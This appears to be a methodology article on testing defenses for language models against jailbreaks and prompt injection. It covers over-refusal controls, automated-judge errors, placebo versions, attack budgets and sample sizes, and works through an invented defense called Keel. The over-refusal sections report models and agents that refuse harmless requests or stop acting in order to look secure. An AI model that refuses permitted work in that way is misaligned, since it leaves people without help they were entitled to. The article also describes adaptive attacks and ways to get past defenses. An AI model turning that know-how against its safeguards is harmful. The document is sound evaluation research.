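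The test also needs enough harmless prompts to detect a rise in over-refusal. With 200 per version, and treating the two samples as independent, the 95% interval for the 8.5-point rise runs from about 0 to 17 points. A smaller test could easily have found "no significant increase". Researchers who test safety on many requests but over-refusal on only a few can therefore miss a real increase in over-refusal.

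In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues applied the same strict correction for multiple comparisons to safety and over-refusal. Having a guardrail screen each request again after it was restated in plain words raised over-refusal by 1.0 to 27.5 points, depending on the condition. This second screening significantly improved safety in eight comparisons and significantly increased over-refusal in eight.

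### Which harmless requests should the test use?

A 2024 dispute over circuit breakers was about this question. Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal on 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.2% for the original Llama-3 to 6.2% for the circuit-breaker version. They called this considerably lower than the 20.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

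Other researchers then tested the released model on OR-Bench as well as on a smaller WildChat sample of 200 requests. They found these refusal rates, in percent:

| Model | OR-Bench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 38.5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 20 |

The circuit-breaker model refuses less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, but more than four times as often on OR-Bench.

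One of the researchers read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused, and concluded that most of these refusals had little to do with detecting harm. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the judge sometimes mislabeled an answer as a refusal. Claude's 20% refusal rate is therefore a poor benchmark for judging how cautious a safety defense has made a model.

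The same researcher suspected that circuit breakers had made Llama-3 refuse requests containing alarming words. The model refused a request for help with Covid when the user added that the treatment shouldn't break the law. Another participant pointed out that this couldn't fully explain the refusals, because the model also refused harmful requests that contained no such words or were in French.

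WildChat and OR-Bench can both be fair tests, because they measure different things. A company that wants to know how often its users will meet a needless refusal should test on ordinary requests, ideally its own. On WildChat, circuit breakers added about 4 refusals per 100 requests. A researcher who wants to know whether the defense moved the model's refusal threshold needs borderline requests, because ordinary traffic contains too few of them to show a shift clearly. The two results are consistent if roughly one WildChat request in ten is as borderline as those in OR-Bench, since a tenth of the 34.5-point rise on OR-Bench is about 3.5 points.

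OR-Bench is the better control for separating the sources of a defense's gain. It also casts some doubt on the comparison between circuit breakers and probes, because Zou and colleagues matched the two methods only on WildChat. If the probes refused far fewer OR-Bench prompts than circuit breakers did, part of the circuit breakers' lead came from a stricter threshold. Setting the probes to refuse 38.5% of OR-Bench prompts and attacking them again would show whether it did.

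One participant in the discussion saw no great harm in refusing oddly worded requests, such as one for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". A developer may reasonably choose to be that strict, but could also make the original model stricter without circuit breakers, perhaps with a system prompt. A fair test would compare circuit breakers with that stricter version.

The choice of harmless requests can also reverse a ranking. In the guardrail study, Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on 100 requests of each kind, all sent as plain text:

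| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Hard harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

When blocked harmless requests are subtracted from blocked harmful ones, WildGuard leads 87 to 80 on ordinary requests but trails 22 to 71 on hard ones.

Ability tests are even worse than ordinary conversations at revealing over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined defenses for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Two defenses that add protective text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO, caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points, respectively. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* also found more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary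 assistant requests. The effect of Self-Reminder varied greatly between models, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

Zou and colleagues used XSTest in training circuit breakers, as an example of what the model should keep answering. The resulting model's low refusal rate on XSTest may therefore not carry over to other prompts.

None of these sets contains harmless requests disguised the way attackers disguise harmful ones. A model could learn to refuse every request hidden in a programming puzzle, and tests on plain requests wouldn't detect it. The matching control would put harmless requests into the same disguise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover such inputs.

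### Agents that stop acting

An AI agent can resist attacks by doing nothing, even if it never writes a refusal. Russinovich therefore set a rule for CounterSteer, the steering defense against prompt injection. When nobody is attacking, the defended agent must not fail to act more often than the undefended one. The rule limits only increases in inaction, because only they can create a false appearance of security.

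In the final tests where the rule applied, the defended agent failed to act at most three quarters as often as the undefended agent. When the undefended agent always acted, there was no ratio to compute, and Russinovich had set no other limit in advance. In those cases the defended agent failed to act up to 5.8% of the time, and Russinovich read the suspicious responses one by one. A fixed limit, such as 5 percentage points, would have covered these cases.

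An agent can also do a task badly without refusing it. When choosing the steering strength, Russinovich therefore required defended agents to keep a minimum of between 65% and 90% of their usual performance.

Results for other defenses on gpt-oss-20b in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks show why such limits matter. Without a defense, 48.3% of attacks succeeded. A filter on the agent's tools reduced this to zero, but the agent completed only 10.9% as many harmless tasks as before. PIGuard, a detector, let through 1.1% of attacks and kept 58.2% of the agent's performance, while CounterSteer let through 9.1% and kept 90.6%. CounterSteer would rank last of the three on attack success alone, even though it preserved the most performance.

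PIGuard did much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it let through 0.6% of attacks and kept 92.3% of performance. But that model completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks even without a defense, so there were few successes for false alarms to prevent.

### Lost ability

A defense can also lower the ASR by making the model worse at writing answers of any kind, since a garbled answer rarely counts as harmful. The control should therefore match the defended model in ability as well as in over-refusal.

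Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. DeepRefusal left Llama-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost unchanged (63.8% before, 63.6% after). But on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers out of 10, the score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Refusal training with harmful prefixes alone lowered it to 6.28, so about two thirds of the loss came with the training data and the rest with direction removal.

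Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers barely changed Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.6% before and 78.5% after). This is further evidence that the steep fall in Xie and colleagues' results is a copying error.

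## Could the automated judge produce the difference?

A judge's mistakes don't spoil a comparison if they are equally common on both versions of the model. But a defense often changes how a model writes. The long refusals used by Abu Shairah and colleagues include an overview of the harmful topic, the models trained by Yang and colleagues write an assessment of the request before answering, and circuit breakers can turn an answer into gibberish. If a judge misclassifies such text more or less often than ordinary answers, the measured attack success rate (ASR) changes even if the model gives the same amount of harmful help.

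### How judge errors create a gain

A judge's true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that it correctly flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these rates determine the average result of a test:

measured ASR = (true-positive rate × true ASR) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

In an invented example, the undefended and defended models both give harmful answers to 50% of requests. The judge's false-positive rate is 5% for both. Its true-positive rate is 90% for the undefended model but only 66% for the defended one, whose harmful answers are worded more cautiously:

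undefended: (90% × 50%) + (5% × 50%) = 47.5%

defended: (66% × 50%) + (5% × 50%) = 35.5%

A paper would report a gain of 12 points, although the defense did nothing.

This can't happen if the judge has the same two rates for both versions, because then:

measured difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones, a real gain of 20 points would appear as 17, and a gain of zero would appear as zero. Other judges shrink real gains much more. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds standard tests, misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. It would show less than half of any real difference, and it would flag about 38% of the responses from a system that never gave a harmful answer. The benchmark's developers also warn that the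 error may vary with the attack and the system, in which case it would not cancel out.

Missed harmful answers matter more when the true ASR is high, and false positives matter more when it is low. The 24-point fall in the true-positive rate creates a false gain of 12 points when the true ASR is 50%, but only about 1 point when it is 5%, because there are few harmful answers to miss. If the true ASR is 5% for both versions, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 2% creates a false gain of almost 3 points.

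### Judges react to style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone can change a judge's verdict. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful according to human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels 99% to 100% of the time. The rewriting therefore left the harm almost unchanged.

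The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original style and 36% when they read like stories. The same change raised ShieldGemma's miss rate from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges' miss rates.

HarmBench's false-positive rate also fell with the story style, from 22% to 14%. Since half of the responses were harmful, its measured ASR would have dropped from 55% to 39%, while Llama Guard's would have risen from 54% to 58%. A defense that only made a model write stories would therefore appear to work under HarmBench and to make the model slightly less safe under Llama Guard. HarmBench's overall accuracy fell by only 8 points, from 83% to 75%, so a paper that reported only accuracy would understate the problem.

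The 24-point rise in missed harm amounts to 12 responses out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. The experiment shows that judges are sensitive to style, but few defenses make a model tell stories, so the effect of any particular defense on a judge must be measured separately.

Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each response, without removing anything harmful. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful responses, and HarmBench missed 12%. The researchers designed these additions to fool judges, but a defense that taught a model to surround its answers with long safety advice might have a similar effect by accident.

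### Errors by attack and by model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the results of real attacks. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models. They sent the requests unchanged many times, and also used GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, and Best-of-N, which retries a request with small random changes up to 10,000 times. The StrongREJECT judge selected the responses that looked harmful. People rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

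The paper says people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 selected responses harmful and gives the share as 78%, but 1,437 is only 22% of 6,642. The lower share is probably correct, because the researchers also report that higher ratings were rarer. If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four out of five responses it flagged.

The researchers next gave four other judges 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Performance varied by model and by attack. For requests sent unchanged, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Llama, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 64% of the time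 for GCG and 48% of the time for the judge-guided version.

These accuracies are less alarming than they would be on an ordinary test, because the responses were unusually hard to judge. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, where people also labeled responses that the judge had called safe, a different judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of 600 responses.

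*A Coin Flip for Safety* also corrects attack success rates (ASRs) for false positives by multiplying each measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

But this correction can't reveal missed harm, because the human raters never saw harmful answers that StrongREJECT called safe. In the invented example, it would lower the undefended ASR from 47.5% to 45% and the defended ASR from 35.5% to 33%, leaving the false gain at 12 points. The study also didn't test any defenses, though the researchers suspect that the gibberish from circuit breakers would make judging even harder.

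Alotaibi and Ahmed provide more direct evidence because they compared safeguards on a single model. An annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts labeled 584 of the 2,400 responses to their search attack, mostly ones on which the judge had been undecided. With these labels, the ASR rose by 0 to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. The judge's errors therefore differed more between safeguards than the ASRs of the five weakest safeguards, which were all between 72% and 75%. Only one person labeled the responses, so some of the variation may come from that person's mistakes.

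### Errors that make a defense look worse

False positives inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR), especially for strong defenses. Suppose a defended model has a true ASR of 1%, and the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones as successes. The measured ASR is then 5.85%, and about 85% of the apparent successes are errors. A perfect defense would still score 5%, so the test could barely distinguish the two.

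Allowing many tries increases the effect of the judge's false positives. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will do so about 10% of the time. If the judge had the higher rate on one version's answers and the lower rate on another's, the two versions could differ by more than 50 points in a best-of-100 test even if neither ever gave a harmful answer. Having a person check each response that the judge counted as a success would catch these errors.

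The size of the error also depends on the type of judge. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 1,361 responses and took the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success scored responses 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average. The HarmBench classifier scored them only 0.01 higher. The phrase-matching judge would count a circuit breaker's gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusal phrase.

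Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which two judges often misclassified a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance but rarely made this error with other models. A defense that produced the same behavior in another model could look like a failure.

### Blind human labels

To control for judge error, people need to label a sample of responses from every version in the comparison, under every attack. The labelers should see the original request and the response, but not which version wrote it or what the judge decided. The sample also has to include responses that the judge called safe. The invented example shows why, with 1,000 responses from each version:

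| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge flags | 475 | 355 |
| Harmful responses among those flagged | 450 (95%) | 330 (93%) |
| Responses the judge calls safe | 525 | 645 |
| Harmful responses among those called safe | 50 (10%) | 170 (26%) |

If people check only the flagged responses, the judge looks about equally accurate on both versions. The difference is in the last row. A sample from each group gives an estimate of the true ASR:

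true ASR = (share flagged × share of those that people call harmful) + (share called safe × share of those that people call harmful)

This comes to 50% for both versions. With 100 labels from each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between versions is about 7 points, not counting chance variation in which requests were chosen. That is precise enough to cast doubt on a 12-point gain, but confirming a 3-point gain would take several times as many labels.

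*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* comes close to this design. Two raters labeled 300 responses without knowing the model, the condition or the judge's verdict. The set included responses from undefended models, defended models and models with a random-direction control. The raters agreed on 89% of the responses, and the researchers dropped the 34 that remained unresolved. On one model, Falcon-Mamba, the raters found harmful help in all 20 undefended responses and none of the 18 defended ones, so judge error can't explain the defense's gain on that model.

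The labels did change the result for a control condition. On another model, RWKV-6, the researchers removed either the refusal direction or a random direction to see which made the model comply. With the random direction removed, the ASR was 32.3% according to the judge, but the raters found only 1 harmful response in 17, or 5.9%. With the refusal direction removed, they found 60.7%. The judge therefore probably overstated how often removing a random direction led to harmful responses, which made the effect look less specific to the refusal direction. With only 17 responses, the true figure for the random direction could be as high as about 27%.

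A judge's miss rate is harder to measure when a defense is strong, because there are few successful jailbreaks to check. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge missed 24.7% of successful jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. These rates are close enough that missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain a large difference between the two models. But the labelers found no successful jailbreaks among 100 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody could calculate the judge's miss rate on that model. The human labels alone still give an upper limit of about 3% on the share of such responses that are harmful, if the sample is representative.

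The same team had people do a blind recheck of the 84 responses where the judge and the first labeler disagreed. This lowered the overall share of missed jailbreaks from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rechecking only disagreements favors the judge, because it can turn an apparent error into an agreement but can't uncover cases where the judge and the labeler were both wrong. A random sample of agreements should get the same blind recheck.

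Using several judges is cheaper than human labeling, but it is a weaker check. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had four judges score the same saved responses. All four agreed that the defense lowered the ASR, but the ASRs they reported differed by a factor of two to four. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, two newer judges' ASRs for the same models differed by about 30%. Even agreement between judges isn't proof, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of requests on which judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

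Blinding can also fail if the defended model has a recognizable style. To check for this, researchers can ask the labelers to guess which version wrote each response. If the labelers guess much better than chance, their expectations may have influenced the labels.

The labelers also need a definition of harm that suits the question. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, instructions that would not work still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. *AI Security Leaderboard* counted a response as harmful only if it gave specific, actionable guidance. A defense that made a model's harmful answers vaguer without making it refuse more often could show no gain under the first definition and a large gain under the second. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* avoids part of this problem by rating separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry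 it out. A response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it scores low on the first scale and high on the second.

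## How should a defense be tested so that its mechanism's share is known?

To measure a mechanism's share of the gain, researchers need to compare versions of the model that differ only in the mechanism, attack every version equally hard, and score every version equally accurately. Published advice covers much of this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for defenses of image classifiers, and Tramèr and colleagues showed how to design an attack around a particular defense. For language models, Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time breaking their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to try. Chouldechova and colleagues call for like-for-like comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) and advise researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

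The design below takes its attacks and scoring mostly from that advice. Its set of versions, and the way it interprets their results together, combine controls that different teams have run one or two at a time. The design is a proposal that researchers have not agreed on as a standard.

The nearest precedent is a step in Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Defenses often include parts unrelated to security, such as a component that restores lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the protective parts and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the cause is probably something other than the defense.

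### The versions to compare

| Version | Rival explanation it tests | Defenses it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | The model already resisted these attacks | All |
| Same-data refusal training | More practice at refusing would have done as well | Fine-tuning |
| Mechanism-off version | The rest of the package did the work | Any defense with a part that researchers can switch off |
| Placebo | Any change of the same size would have done as well | Steering (random direction), training on special text (unrelated text), guardrails (random blocking) |
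| Simple competitor | A cheaper method would have done as well | All |
| Full defense | None; every other version is compared with it | All |

For a fine-tuning defense, the mechanism-off version is often the same model as one given refusal training on the same data, because setting the weight of the new training objective to zero leaves ordinary refusal training.

The simple competitor could be a safety instruction, a probe, or steering along an ordinary refusal direction. It should get as many rounds of tuning as the defense, against the same validation attacks.

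A guardrail's placebo needs no new queries, because a guardrail that blocked harmful requests at random would leave an expected ASR of:

undefended ASR × (1 − share of requests blocked)

In the household-robot test, Llama Guard 3 Vision did no better than this.

Researchers should also test the undefended model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a null test, in which both samples come from the same model and any difference between them must be noise. The noise can be large. When Russinovich tested undefended models on the same AgentDojo cases, the baselines ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, even though the models always picked the most likely next word. Zhang and colleagues also measured drifts of up to 10 points between rounds of testing, so testing all versions in the same period is safer.

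### The attacks

Testers should re-tune the attacks for each version and give every version the same attack budget. The attacks should include the plain request repeated many times, an existing prompt template that disguises the request, an automatic search for prompts that work, and at least one attack designed specifically to get past the defense. The controls also need attacks designed against them, so if the simple competitor is a probe, for example, one attack should be designed to get past the probe.

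A new attack can fail because it is a bad attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model deliberately made weak.

They also recommend computing attacks on a similar, undefended model and trying them on the defended one. Researchers with several versions of a model can easily extend this by trying every prompt that broke one version on all the others. If a prompt tuned to the control breaks the defended model where the direct attack failed, the direct attack was too weak.

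Researchers should report the results as curves showing the share of requests broken after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting failure rates at several budgets and keeping a record of each attempt.

Testing at a single budget may not distinguish the versions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much we learn when an attack fails. If an attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, a failure is nine times as likely on a safe model. If it breaks both 90% of the time, a failure is equally likely on either, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Likewise, we can't tell the versions apart at a budget where they all break equally often.

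Human testers also need equal conditions across versions of the defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers how the defense works, so they can't be blind to which version they face. But researchers can assign testers to versions at random, describe each version accurately and allow the same number of hours for each.

### Refusals, judging and guardrails

When researchers match the defense and its controls on over-refusal, they should choose the settings using one set of borderline harmless requests and check them on another.

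A non-significant difference in over-refusal is weak evidence that two versions match. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds, which are set in advance at the largest difference that counts as negligible. With a bound of 3 points, researchers can call two versions matched only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 3 points of zero.

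To check the judge, people should label a sample of responses from every version under every attack, including responses the judge called safe, without knowing the version or the judge's verdict. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the user's input, describes a partial check of this kind, in which three people independently reviewed a subset of the judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Breaking such labels down by defense would also show whether the judge's errors differed between defenses.

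The log for a system with a guardrail should record, for each query, whether the guardrail fired and how the model answers without the guardrail. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a bad comparison is often impossible to fix afterwards without such detailed records.

### How many requests?

For two versions with true ASRs p₁ and p₂, tested on separate samples, the usual approximation is:

requests per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

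The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. To tell 10% from 5%, researchers need:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

With 100 requests per version, a common number, they would detect this difference only about 27% of the time. To tell 1% from 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 requests per version.

Pairing makes the test more efficient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question whenever both answer the same questions. Some harmful requests are hard to get answered by any version, and pairing removes that source of noise. The pairs should be the underlying requests, since the re-tuned attack prompts will differ between versions. If b is the share of requests that break only the control, and c is the share that break only the defended model, then:

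requests = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose 6% of requests break only the control and 1% break only the defended model. The gap is still 5 points, but about 210 requests are now enough. If no request breaks only the defended model, about 150 will do. (Miller gives an example in which the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and says that pairing cuts the variance by a third. By Miller's own formula, it cuts the variance by half.)

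Zhang et al. and Russinovich both used McNemar's test, which is made for paired successes and failures. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports unpaired tests, which usually need more requests than paired tests to detect the same difference.

Rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate requests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Researchers can avoid understating the standard error by treating each request, with all its rewordings and repeated answers, as one unit. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the model's behavior and can increase the noise.

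### How many training runs?

Testing on more requests can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose the ASR of a single run typically differs from the method's average by 2 points. If researchers train the defense and the control once each, the difference in ASR has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points from training variation alone, however many requests they use. With five runs of each, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points.

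Placebos need repeated draws for the same reason. For a steering defense, the 19 random directions needed for a permutation test take fairly little compute, because none of them requires training. Nineteen placebo models may be too many to train for a fine-tuning defense, and a handful will show only roughly how much the results vary.

Researchers should write down the main comparison, the budget, the size of the predicted gap and the rule for dropping data before the final test, because results from development may not hold. In Russinovich's work on CounterSteer, one alternative configuration beat the chosen one in every development comparison, then did worse in the single final test. Russinovich also found that 12 of the 52 test cases in one set differed from a development case only in capitalization or a single space. Researchers should remove such near-copies before the final test.

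When researchers think of a distinction only after collecting their data, a good remedy is to register predictions and test them on new conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this after deciding late to separate guardrail blocks from model refusals, and their predictions held on 20 new combinations of conditions.

### An invented defense from start to finish

Suppose a team proposes a defense called Keel. It fine-tunes a model on 4,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 4,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. An extra training objective pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward a fixed "stop" direction, which is supposed to trigger a refusal. In a first test, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 60% to 5%.

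The team now trains two controls with the same data, adapters and number of steps. One sets the weight of the extra objective to zero, which makes it ordinary refusal training. The other is a placebo that pushes the activations toward a new random direction in each training run. As a simple competitor, the team trains a linear probe on the same examples. Each method gets 20 rounds of tuning, and the team varies the number of harmless training examples, or the probe's threshold, until every method refuses about 15% of borderline harmless requests.

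The final test has 450 new harmful requests and five training runs of each trained version. Before it starts, the team registers one main comparison, between Keel and refusal training after 100 tries per request with an attack designed for each version. The team predicts a gap of at least 10 points. Blind labels then show that the judge makes similar errors on all the versions.

Here are three ways the test could turn out (all figures are ASR in percent, averaged over training runs):

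| Version | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Same-data refusal training | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Placebo | 6 | 28 | 7 |
| Linear probe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keel | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The total gain is 55 points every time. With two controls in a row, it splits into refusal training, the effect of pushing the activations in any direction, and the effect of the chosen direction:

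A: 55 = (60 − 7) + (7 − 6) + (6 − 5) = 53 + 1 + 1

B: 55 = (60 − 30) + (30 − 28) + (28 − 5) = 30 + 2 + 23

C: 55 = (60 − 30) + (30 − 7) + (7 − 5) = 30 + 23 + 2

In outcome A, refusal training accounts for nearly all of the gain. Keel beats refusal training by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 if single training runs vary by about 2 points, as before. The data therefore made the model safer, but the test found no clear benefit from the mechanism.

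The rest of the curve could change that conclusion, because a control with an ASR of 7% leaves little room for improvement. If the ASR after 1,000 tries were 45% for refusal training and 15% for Keel, the extra objective would help against more persistent attackers. The team had registered the comparison at 100 tries, so it should present this as a new finding and confirm it on new requests.

In outcome B, the chosen direction accounts for 23 points, with a margin of about 5. This is strong evidence for the mechanism the team described, at least for this attack and model.

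Outcome C is the easiest to misread. Keel beats refusal training by 25 points, so the team's main prediction was right, but a random direction works almost as well as the "stop" direction. The extra objective therefore helps, but probably not for the reason the team gave. Without the placebo, a paper would have reported outcomes B and C in the same way.

Comparing Keel with the probe helps a company decide whether Keel is worth its extra complexity. The probe leaves an ASR of 20% in all three cases, while Keel leaves 5%, so Keel is worth it to a company that cares about the 15-point difference. If the probe had also reached 5%, outcome B would still show that the mechanism works, but most companies would have little reason to choose Keel.

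### Is this too expensive?

Training the controls may take less time than the rest of the test. Keel needs 15 training runs, which would take five hours in total if each took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, as circuit-breaker training did.

Attacks can take far more compute. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, which is 256,000 queries per request. For 450 requests, that is about 115 million queries for every model tested. Few academic groups could run that many queries for every training run, so they might run GCG on one model per version and a random 100 requests, and use attacks that need fewer queries for the rest. The GCG tests could then detect only large gaps.

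Teams can also run the controls in stages, starting with refusal training on the same data. If that matches the defense over the whole curve, they can skip the placebo, because the defense has no gain to explain. A team that planned to attack six rival defenses can attack five and run a control in place of the sixth.

Publishing the trained controls along with the defense would help others continue the work. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and colleagues re-tested published defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

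### Without a standard attack, can a comparison be fair?

Researchers have not agreed on a standard adaptive attack for language models. Nasr and colleagues consider automated attacks useful but not yet reliable, and they warn against treating any of them as a target for defenses to beat. Two designers could therefore test the same mechanism and get different results.

Spending equal hours attacking each version doesn't guarantee attacks of equal quality. An attacker may have a good idea for the control and none for the defended model. Trying each successful prompt on every version reduces this problem, and so does having a second team attack all the versions. The mechanism's measured share still applies only to the attacks and budgets tested, and a later attack may change it.

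### Deployers and indivisible defenses

A company that only wants to choose a product can skip the placebo and the mechanism-off version. It needs to test the undefended system, the full system and the simple competitor, each set up as the company would install it.

Removing one part is a fair test even if the developers say their defense works only as a whole. If two parts depend on each other, the two-by-two design will show a positive interaction, and the developers can credit the combination. The number of versions doubles with each added part, so four parts need 16. A smaller plan tests only the 10 versions that have none of the parts, all of them, just one or all but one. It can miss an interaction that appears only when exactly two parts are present.

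If removing a part makes the whole system fail, researchers can replace it with a placebo and then should retune the remaining settings. In Keel, the placebo is a random direction, which leaves every component running and changes only the target.

### A minimum version

A small group can still separate a mechanism from the rest of its package if the effect is large. It would need:

- the undefended model, the full defense and one control, which should be same-data refusal training for a fine-tuning defense and a set of random directions for a steering defense;
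- 200 harmful requests and 200 borderline harmless ones, with the same requests for every version;
- one adaptive attack, tuned separately to the defense and the control, and the plain request repeated as many times;
- a day of attacking by hand, divided equally between the defense and the control;
- 200 blind labels, with 50 responses that the judge flagged and 50 that it called safe from both the defense and the control.

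With 200 requests per version, the group could tell a rate of 20% from a rate of 10% about 80% of the time, even without pairing. Telling 10% from 5% with the same number of requests would take a favorable pattern of pairs. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these power calculations, including for requests whose results are linked across models, and corrects for multiple comparisons.

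The group should train each version at least three times if it can. If it trains each version only once, its conclusion applies to those particular models and may not hold for the method.

### What to claim when a control is missing

Papers with incomplete tests can still be useful if they describe their results accurately. Using Keel's figures, suitable wording might be:

| What is missing | What the paper can say |
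|---|---|
| Same-data refusal training | "Our training procedure lowered ASR from 60% to 5%. We don't know how much of this came from the refusal examples." |
| Placebo | "Adding the objective lowered ASR. We did not test whether another direction would work as well." |
| Re-tuned attacks | "The model resisted prompts written for the original model." |
| Matched over-refusal | "ASR fell by 55 points, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by 12." |
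| Judge check for each version | "According to this judge, ASR fell by 55 points." |
| Separate guardrail counts | "The guarded system refused more attacks." |
| Repeated training | "This trained model had a lower ASR than the original." |

A result of zero also needs careful wording. Kaur considers a test of 520 requests in which no attack succeeds. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true success rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower of those two rates. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the defense and its control both score zero on 520 requests, the results show that neither failed often under this attack, but not which one fails less.
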